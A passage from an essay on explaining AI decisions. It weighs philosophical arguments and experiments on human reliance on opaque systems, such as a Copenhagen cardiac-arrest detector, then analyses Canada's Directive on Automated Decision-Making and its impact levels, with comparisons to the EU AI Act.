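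The argument works against a ban on every medical system that doctors cannot explain, because the same rule would have banned lithium. Hatherley and colleagues accept that much. But the comparison with drugs gives less support to the cardiac-arrest detector. We trust a drug whose mechanism is unknown because patients who take it do better than patients who don't. The detector's early reputation came from its accuracy on recorded calls, and when researchers tested it much as they would test a drug, they found no significant benefit. By London's own standard, then, trials like Copenhagen's are better evidence than accuracy scores.

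An alert also does nothing for the patient unless the dispatcher acts on it, while an aspirin, once swallowed, acts on her body even if her doctor has doubts about it.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view, called *computational reliabilism*, in 2021. They hold that people are justified in believing a system's results, even if the system remains opaque, as long as a reliable process produced them. A process is reliable if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could then be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose that a reliable program recommends, even though nobody can trace how the program chose it.

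Durán and Jongsma want evidence of reliability from formal methods, expert knowledge and established research practice, as well as a high test score. Buijsman gives the example of a program that labels people as criminals from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a test, but it would still fail Durán and Jongsma's standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

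This standard is hard to apply to the detector because the program's reliability depends on whether it raises an alarm. When it raises no alarm, it is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, but a program that never raised one would be right about 99.3 per cent of the time. When it does raise an alarm, it is usually wrong, so a dispatcher who believed only what is usually true would disbelieve every alert. She should often send an ambulance anyway, because missing an arrest is much worse than a wasted journey. Durán and Jongsma could reply that using the program competently includes knowing all this. That seems right, but then she needs to know more than that the system is reliable to decide how to respond to an alert.

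### Justifying the system instead of explaining it

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose that when a model is too complex to read, we ask whether people have good reasons to use it instead of how it reached its output. They think its use is justified if there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. If it is also reliable, they think people can trust it without understanding it.

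They compare this to an appeal court. The appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound. She does not try to find out what really led him to his decision, which he may not know himself. They argue that a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney likewise needs to hear why that placement is right, and that a technical account of the calculation will not tell him.

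Two of their imaginary cases support the distinction. In the first, an algorithm ranks 100 kidney patients. The top half are all white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the bottom half are all healthy black patients in their twenties. Knowing exactly how the algorithm works would not make that ranking acceptable. In the second, a simple and otherwise fair allocation rule penalizes anyone who drives a red sports car. Everybody can understand that rule, and understanding it makes them trust it less.

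To justify using the cardiac-arrest detector, the emergency service would have to weigh the extra arrests recognised against the extra ambulances sent, and say who would be worse off. It would also have to defend using a program that works less well for callers with foreign accents. Citizens could argue about all of this without knowing anything about neural networks.

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from political philosophy. He is replying to Maclure, who argues that institutions owe people publicly acceptable reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests, and that medical AI must therefore be explainable. Da Silva accepts the first claim but not the second. He thinks people are owed reasons why a tool is permitted, and that research ethics boards, clinical trials and safety regulators can supply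 these without an explanation of how the tool works inside. Instead of requiring explanations, he would strengthen those institutions and adopt stricter standards of evidence.

One weakness of the appeal-court comparison is that an appeal judge can review a decision because the trial judge gave reasons for it, whereas the detector gives none. Babic and colleagues concede that a judge's real motive matters if there is evidence that he took a bribe. A hidden racial factor in a kidney-transplant queue seems to matter for much the same reason, so a sound public justification cannot make the actual causes irrelevant.

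Their proposal is most convincing as an answer to the people who decide whether to buy the system, who have months to study its results. A dispatcher has seconds to decide whether to believe an alert about a particular caller, and she can't decide that from the fact that her employer was justified in installing the program.

### Judging a single output

Hatherley and colleagues argue that London overlooks the people who have to use these systems. Some clinicians don't need great accuracy from a program. In a study by Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted a program only to point out suspicious regions of an image for them to examine themselves. Clinicians may also refuse to use a system they can't understand, in which case its accuracy benefits nobody. Hatherley and colleagues think this gives developers a reason to build interpretable systems, even if the clinicians' refusal is mere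 prejudice.

They also argue that the clinicians may be right. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they have also seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. A less accurate system that doctors use properly could therefore help patients more than a better one they ignore, so on this view insisting on the most accurate black box can also be a lethal prejudice.

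The Copenhagen trial fits this argument but doesn't confirm it, since the dispatchers may have had other reasons for ignoring the alerts. The argument also holds only if explanations can change how people respond, and Hatherley and colleagues doubt that the usual after-the-fact methods can do this. If a program highlights part of a breast scan and classifies the patient as high-risk, a doctor who disagrees learns which area influenced the result but has little reason to change her mind. Hatherley and colleagues are more hopeful about models designed to be understandable from the start, which Rudin also recommends.

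Buijsman makes the problem more precise. A person working with an accurate system should follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and an overall accuracy score doesn't tell her which of these she is facing. He cites experiments in which people made both kinds of mistake:

- Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who worked alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those who could revise their answers after seeing the output of an 86 per cent accurate system were right 53.9 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed.
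- Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. They spent less time on the task, apparently because they trusted the better system to do it for them.

Telling people a system's accuracy does not seem to solve this. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, people told that a system was 95 per cent accurate agreed with it 81 per cent of the time, and those told it was 60 per cent accurate still agreed 75 per cent of the time.

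These experiments are about hotel reviews and job applications, so they are only indirect evidence about emergencies. But they show that making a system more accurate can leave decisions no better, or make them worse. Buijsman can therefore object to London and to Durán and Jongsma without claiming that explanations matter more than patients' health.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

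The evidence that explanations solve the problem is much weaker than the evidence that the problem exists. Da Silva describes two studies of medical decisions. In the first, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) found that people made more accurate judgements with an explainable neural network. But they could do worse than usual when the AI was faulty, and it was unclear whether explanations reduced that risk. Users also began to ignore the tool over time. In the second, on psychiatric treatment, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that giving clinicians an explanation made them more likely to follow inaccurate recommendations.

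The Jacobs result is the more worrying one, because clinicians need explanations most when the system is wrong. It is also easy to understand, since an explanation makes advice look considered, and a busy doctor may assume the reasons are good just because they were given.

Other results are mostly disappointing too. Buijsman cites several studies, including one by Nagendran and colleagues (2023) on doctors' prescriptions, in which feature scores or counterfactuals did little or nothing to improve how people relied on a system. People in such studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do next, so he thinks the methods had failed to explain it to them, not that explanations are useless.

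Buijsman can make this reply without simply calling any explanation that doesn't help a bad one, because he uses prediction as a separate test of understanding, much as Páez does. Hospitals still have a practical problem, because the explanations available to them are the ones that failed the test.

The explanations may have failed partly because they depend on details that don't matter to the doctor. Hildt describes a project in which Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to detect stages of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. All three were more than 82 per cent accurate. When the researchers used LIME to find the brain areas behind each network's classifications, the areas overlapped only partly. A neurologist who saw the areas for only one network might reasonably, but wrongly, take them as a guide to where the disease shows.

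Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easier to check. Buijsman reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) designed such explanations, and that people who saw them relied less on wrong advice and performed better overall. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, a chatbot gave some people only the answers to reasoning puzzles and gave others an explanation as well. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after it started making mistakes.

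A written solution to a puzzle is a special case because the reader can check the steps, as she can with Claude's account of carrying the 1. Many medical judgements have no such steps to follow. Hildt says that there is still little data on the effects of explanations in medicine, and that researchers need to study particular tools in use.

### A question instead of a verdict

Buijsman suggests a way to use an opaque system without asking anyone to judge its outputs. The system can do a different job from the person using it, so that the person can explain the final decision without referring to the system. His example is a program by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that helps doctors diagnose sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than giving a diagnosis. The doctor bases the diagnosis on the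 test results.

The Copenhagen alert gave the dispatcher a verdict to act on or ignore. An alert could instead prompt her to ask whether the patient is breathing normally. If the caller said no, she would have a reason to send help that she could explain to anyone, regardless of how the program had flagged the call. Nobody has shown that this would work better, and the question would use up part of the 20 seconds. It would also not help patients whose arrests the program misses.

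A second arrangement comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine each scan. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) replaced one of them with an AI system that worked independently. They referred the patient for further tests if either the radiologist or the system found signs of cancer, so the radiologist didn't have to decide whether to believe the system. The arrangement saved a good deal of work and detected more cancers.

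An emergency service could adopt the same rule and send a full response whenever the dispatcher suspects an arrest or the program flags one. In Copenhagen, that would have meant detecting the 54 extra arrests and sending the 1,519 extra ambulances. Dispatchers would no longer need an explanation of each alert, but the service would need to justify the rule to the public, including the people who might wait longer for an ambulance because of it.

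## Canada's rules for automated decisions: explanation that deepens with impact

A government that uses many systems to automate decisions about visas, benefits and hiring needs a general rule for how much to explain about each one. Canada's federal government has had one since April 2019. Before a department starts using a system, it must answer a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines what the department must explain to the people affected.

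Canada's rules for automated decisions come from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees how the federal government is run. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies a principle of administrative law to software. Under that principle, the more significant a decision is, the more fairness officials owe the person it affects. For example, an official who refuses someone entry to the country owes them more fairness than one who refuses them a camping permit.

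### Which systems count

A system falls under the Directive only if it helps to make an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It must also replace or assist human judgment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Covered | Not covered |
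|---|---|
| Estimating the probability that a payment is fraudulent | Filtering spam |
| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria the machine defined | Sorting them by age or province, as the law prescribes |
| Summarising a client's file for the officer who decides | Summarising a news article for colleagues |
| Recommending that an officer approve or refuse a benefit | Calculating a cost from published prices |

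The Directive applies regardless of the technology a system uses. It covers a short list of rules if people used their judgment to write it, so it would cover the imaginary bank's formula if a department used the formula to award loans. Robbins should approve, because the duty to explain depends on the decision and the Directive exempts many harmless systems. He would probably object that it still allows machine learning for decisions that need explaining.

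The Directive covers about 97 federal institutions. It excludes national security systems and the Canada Revenue Agency, whose own statute exempts it. It also doesn't bind private companies, so a Canadian in CK's position could not use it against a phone operator.

### From answers to a level

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

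| Area | What it asks about, for example | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Whether the clients belong to disadvantaged groups | 22 |
| System | Who developed it and what it can do | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain how it arrives at its outputs | 15 |
| Decision | What kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 52 |
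| Data | Whether it uses personal information | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks. If it gets at least 80 per cent of these points, it may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. Dividing the result by 169 gives a percentage, which determines the level:

| Level | Percentage | Impact | Typical effects of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
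| I | 0–25 | Little or none | Brief and reversible |
| II | 26–50 | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible |
| III | 51–75 | High | Ongoing and hard to reverse |
| IV | 76–100 | Very high | Permanent |

Suppose a department builds a program that recommends who should get a small grant for home repairs. It scores 7 points for the project, 5 for the system, 5 for the algorithm, 4 for the decision, 14 for impact and 13 for data. The total is 48 out of 169, or 28.4 per cent, so the program is at Level II. An applicant who doesn't get the grant will receive an explanation of her own case.

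If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risks, just over 80 per cent, its score falls to 0.85 × 48 = 40.8, or 24.1 per cent, and the program drops to Level I. The Directive then requires only a general explanation on a website. With 61 points, the department would not get the deduction and would still have to give her an individual explanation.

One of the questions about reducing risks is whether the system produces reasons for its decisions. A department could therefore earn the last few points it needs by making the program able to explain each refusal, and so escape the duty to explain them. It would probably send the reasons anyway, and other laws may require it to.

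The level also depends on more than the stakes of the decision. The questions about the decision and its impact are worth 60 points together, or about 36 per cent of the total. A system that scored all 60 and nothing elsewhere would reach only Level II, while one that scored none of them could in theory collect 109 points elsewhere and reach Level III. Real systems are unlikely to score so unevenly, since a decision that can ruin someone usually draws on sensitive data. Still, data is worth slightly more points than impact, which makes sense for deciding how well to protect a database but less sense for deciding what to tell a refused applicant.

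### What each level adds

In the April 2023 version of the Directive, the main requirements were as follows:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, after a refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Notice that a system is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | As Level III |
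| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | A person | A person |
| Approval before use | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Explanation deepens only once, between Levels I and II. Someone who loses a benefit because of a Level II system gets the same kind of explanation as someone whose life a Level IV system has permanently changed. Above Level II, the government mostly adds people who check the system. (A department may publish the system's technical details in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting the experts.)

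The documentation published at Levels III and IV is a partial exception. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies describe an earlier version of this requirement, which covered how the system's components work, how it supports the decision, what data trained it and what any reviews found. They class this as notification rather than explanation because it doesn't concern a particular decision. Applicants, journalists and lawyers could still learn a good deal from it.

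The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the main changes as greater transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal from the review that led to these amendments, kept the single step but described both kinds of explanation in more detail. Under the proposal, a department would publish a general explanation of every system, covering:

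- the system's role in the decision
- the data that go into it, where they come from and how the department collects them
- the criteria for evaluating those data, and what the system does with them
- the output, and how to interpret it
- the principal factors behind a decision
- the results of any reviews or audits.

At Levels II to IV, a person who lost a benefit or service, or who faced regulatory action, would also receive:

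- the reason or justification for the decision
- the principal factors that led to the system's output, for example through a description of the scoring or the weights of certain factors
- an account of how officers used the output
- a link to the general explanation.

For the home-repair grant, the department might tell the applicant that the program gave her a low priority score, mainly because her house is new and her income is above the median. It might also tell her that an officer refused her application after reading the score and her file. Loomis would have benefited from the item about officers, because he knew his scores but could only guess how much they had influenced the judge.

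The phrase "reason or justification" carries the same risk as the ICO's emphasis on justification, that the reasons given will not be the real ones. The proposal reduces this risk by also requiring a description of how the system reached its output. It would not require the department to say what would have changed the result, which the CJEU suggested as a possible explanation in CK's case. An applicant who received the weights could often work that out herself, at least for a simple scoring rule.

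### From "on request" to a list of contents

An early draft of the rules had more steps. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* distinguished systems that recommend from systems that decide:

| Level | Draft: the system recommends | Draft: the system decides | April 2023 version, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No explanation | On request; a page of frequently asked questions could be enough | General, published |
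| II | No explanation | On request | Individual, after a refusal or regulatory action |
| III | On request | With every decision | As Level II |
| IV | With every decision | With every decision | As Level II |

The later rule is better for most people at the lower levels. A right to an explanation on request helps people who know about it and have time to ask, and refused applicants often lack both the knowledge and the time. Dropping the distinction between recommending and deciding was also sensible, because an officer with a hundred files to finish may accept whatever the program recommends. The CJEU closed a similar gap when it treated SCHUFA's score as a decision.

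At Levels III and IV, however, the draft required an explanation with every decision, including the variables behind that decision, while the later version requires an individual explanation only after a refusal or regulatory action. Someone who receives a smaller benefit than she expected may not count as refused, although she has much the same reason to ask why.

Both the draft and the first official versions called for a "meaningful explanation" without defining it. Bitar and colleagues, who were on the team responsible for the policy, found that this caused problems for everyone involved. One department might send its clients a full account of how it reached a decision while another sent a few lines, so people in similar positions would be treated unequally. Departments had to ask the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat for advice case by case. The vagueness also created legal risks,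 because under administrative law, rules should be clear enough for people to know what they require. The Secretariat's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* (2023) added that it was unclear how departments should publish explanations.

Bitar and colleagues looked to France for a remedy. A 2016 French law, with details added by a 2017 decree, entitles people to be told four things about an automated administrative decision: how and how much the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters it applied to the person's case and how it weighted them, and what operations it carried out. The reviewers proposed a similar list for Canada, and the April 2023 version of the Directive introduced a list of what an explanation must describe.

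The Directive lists the topics to cover but doesn't specify how well to cover them, so a department could technically address every one in phrases too vague to be useful. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Directive, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca that people putting it into practice had looked for the standard they needed to meet, and that nobody had developed one.

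Under the CJEU's approach, an explanation must let a person understand the decision well enough to contest it. This is a better test of quality than the list, but the list is much easier to follow, and a civil servant drafting a standard letter may not know how to pass the test. The two would work well together, since departments could use the list to decide what to include and the test to judge whether they have said enough.

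### One threshold in the EU

The EU's AI Act more simply applies most of its duties to a single class of "high-risk" systems, whose uses are listed in an annex. Article 13 is for the organisations that use these systems, while Article 86 gives rights to the people affected. If a decision based on a listed system has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article requires anything for systems outside the high-risk class.

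Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) points out that credit scoring is on the list. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR partly does. The new right should therefore matter most where a decision is not fully automated and the GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply. If a bank employee considers a score along with an interview and a business plan, the applicant may have no claim under the GDPR but could have one under Article 86.

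The starting dates make this harder to follow. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a general starting date of 2 August 2026, which included the right to an explanation in Article 86. The EU then postponed the high-risk duties, so Article 13 will apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay does not clearly apply to it. However, the right concerns high-risk systems, which the Act defines in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until that chapter applies. A person who asks for an explanation now may have to go to court to find out whether that argument is correct.

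A single threshold is easier to explain than a 65-question form, but it matters a lot which systems fall just below it. Some systems can fall outside the high-risk class even though their use is on the list. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the EU's draft guidelines suggest that these may include tools that translate foreign-language applications and programs that summarise medical reports for a case handler. Canada's guide, by contrast, covers summaries of client information that officers use to determine eligibility.

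Canada's position seems better here. Suppose a disabled man applies for a benefit, and a program reduces his 40-page medical file to a half-page summary that omits his worst symptom. A case handler reads only the summary and refuses him for what looks like a good reason. An explanation that doesn't mention the program would leave out the main cause of the refusal, even though the case handler made the decision. She could in theory check the file, but the summary was meant to save her from reading it.

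Canada and the EU have roughly the same three tiers of explanation, but the EU spreads them across separate laws. Canada requires nothing for a spam filter, a published explanation at Level I and an individual explanation from Level II up. In the EU, a spam filter also needs no explanation, a platform has to publish the main criteria of its content feed under the Digital Services Act, and a refused borrower can demand an explanation of her own case under the GDPR. Canada uses one questionnaire to sort every system in its scope, which makes it harder for a department to overlook a tier.

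### What people say they want

Any rule that gives people more explanation as the stakes rise rests on the assumption that people want more explanation when the stakes are higher. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues tested this in seven studies with 2,475 people who were not AI experts, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the first three studies, participants read descriptions of 20 uses of AI, from reviewing parole to organising photos. They rated how important it was for the AI to be explainable or understandable, even if it was accurate, from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important").

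Two of these studies used samples that matched the general population in age, race and gender, with 258 people in the US and 246 in the UK. Nine other people, who did not know what the researchers expected to find, had sorted the uses by stakes and by whether they allocated something scarce. The differences in average ratings were very similar in both countries:

| Comparison | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
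| Medium stakes over low | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| High stakes over medium | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| High stakes over low | +1.49 | +1.52 |
| Scarce resource over none | +0.58 | +0.57 |

A difference of one and a half points on a scale only four points long is large. (For the very first study, the paper reports odds ratios that seem to be logarithms of odds ratios. One comparison described as highly significant has a confidence interval that includes 1, which would be impossible for a real odds ratio.)

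The amount of explanation people wanted rose most between low and medium stakes, which is roughly where Canada moves from a published explanation to an individual one. People wanted still more at high stakes, but the Directive has no further step there. This match is approximate because the study uses three categories and Canada uses four levels.

These comparisons don't show whether the stakes themselves made the difference, since parole and photos differ in many other ways. Nussberger and colleagues therefore asked 84 people about different versions of the same five uses, such as allocating vaccines or choosing which standby passengers get seats. Raising the stakes and making the resource scarce each increased the ratings, independently of each other, so scarcity may deserve a place in the rules alongside harm. When ten people compete for one grant, each loser has a reason to ask why someone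 else won, even if the grant is small.

The first study also supports Canada's choice to treat recommendations and decisions alike. Half of the 170 participants read about systems that only recommended something to a person, and half read about systems that decided for the person. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much explanation they wanted.

In the later studies, participants who had to choose between accuracy and explanation favoured accuracy. They did so when stakes were high and resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanation. The findings are compatible. A patient facing a dangerous operation wants a surgeon who is skilled and who explains the risks, but if she can have only one, she chooses skill because the operation is dangerous.

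The finding is a problem for a rule that sacrifices accuracy to get an explanation, which Canada's doesn't do directly. Bitar and colleagues quote government guidance that tells departments to choose the simplest model that provides the performance, accuracy and interpretability they need. If Rudin is right that readable models are usually as accurate on tables of data about people, most departments won't have to choose between accuracy and explanation. The choice will be harder for a department that wants to use a neural network on medical images.

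An impact score alone may not be enough to determine how much to explain, since two equally serious decisions could differ in how useful an explanation would be. In 2021, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on two citizens' juries in the UK that each spent five days weighing accuracy against explanation. The jurors preferred accuracy in health care, but elsewhere they valued explanation at least as much. One reason they gave was that an explanation helps people improve their prospects, which applies more to a rejected job applicant than to someone having a stroke.

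Preferences are also limited evidence of what institutions owe people. Most of the public might trade explanations for a slightly more accurate benefits system, but the few people it wrongly refuses would still need an explanation to contest the decision.

### Departments grade themselves

The department that wants to use a system also fills in the questionnaire. The senior official responsible for the programme also oversees the assessment, and she may be under pressure to launch on time. A lower impact level means fewer reviews and approvals, so she has an incentive to give optimistic answers, even without lying.

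The instructions make this worse by requiring a department to choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. Suppose the department with the home-repair program had bought the system from a company that wouldn't say much about its data. If three unanswered questions would otherwise have added two points each, the score falls from 48 to 42, or 24.9 per cent, and the program moves to Level I. The applicant loses her individual explanation because the department knows less about its own system. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer and would encourage departments to ask suppliers difficult questions before signing a contract.

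Honest assessors can disagree too. Nine people sorted uses of AI for Nussberger and colleagues, and they agreed on the stakes only 70 per cent of the time, even though they had nothing to gain from their answers. A long questionnaire with fixed points should be more consistent than a general impression, but someone still has to judge whether losing a grant for six months has a moderate or a high impact on a family.

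The Directive partly protects against careless grading. Departments must complete the assessment twice, at the start of the design phase and before launch, and publish it on a government website before using the system, so that anyone can object to the answers. The 2024 proposal would have had the expert reviewers examine the assessment along with the system. But the Directive requires no expert review at Level I, so a department that wrongly places a system there avoids the experts most likely to notice the mistake.

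Publication worked poorly in the early years. By the time of the third review, departments had published only five assessments, although a survey by another agency had found more than 300 AI projects in the government in 2019–20. The figures are not directly comparable, because many of those projects would not have involved administrative decisions and the Directive covers only systems from after April 2020. Bitar and colleagues suspected that some institutions had never heard of the Directive. Some departments published their assessments only after the system was in use, and the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the rules.

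This is an argument for keeping the levels but checking them. Someone has to make the first assessment, and the department usually knows most about how a wrong decision would affect its clients. An independent office could recheck a random sample of Level I ratings each year at little cost, which would give departments a reason to be careful with each one.

### A longer explanation or a different one

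Even a correct impact level may be a poor guide to what explanation people need. The Directive requires an individual explanation for the client, but the impact score also counts harm to communities and ecosystems, and those harmed are often not the client. The scope guide lists permission to sell a medicine as an example of an administrative decision. If a program helped officials approve a dangerous drug, the client would be the manufacturer, which would have no complaint about the approval. The patients who took the drug would have to rely on the general explanation, however high the impact level.

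Delays create a similar problem. A program that sorts visa applications may send one group of applicants to a slower queue without refusing anybody. A student who misses the start of her course as a result may not be entitled to an individual explanation. If people from certain countries wait longer on average, no individual explanation would reveal the pattern, and the remedy is to publish statistics on waiting times. The Directive's duty to monitor outcomes may help more in that case than its duty to explain them.

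Some high-stakes decisions also have to be made quickly. The Copenhagen dispatchers could have used only a much shorter explanation than the service that employed them could. Greater impact may therefore mean that more people need explanations, each of a different kind, rather than that one person needs a longer one.

Canada requires no deeper explanation above Level II, which is less of a defect in this light. A refused applicant who has been told the main factors and how the officer used them may gain little from ten more pages, while a second expert or a human decision-maker could catch an error she would never find. For decisions of very high impact, the Treasury Board must be persuaded that using the system is acceptable. This resembles Babic and colleagues' proposal to justify the system to the public's representatives, but Canada requires it in addition to the explanation.

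People at Levels III and IV might still need a way to check whether their individual explanation is true, which the explanation itself doesn't provide. CK could not verify her score without the formula, and Loomis could not get anyone to open COMPAS for inspection. The 2023 Directive deals with part of this problem. When a department buys proprietary software, the government has to keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to authorise outsiders to examine it. A supplier like Northpointe could not have refused a Canadian department access by claiming that its algorithm was a trade secret. But the contract gives these rights to the government, so an applicant who wants her own expert to test the software has to persuade the government or a court to allow it.
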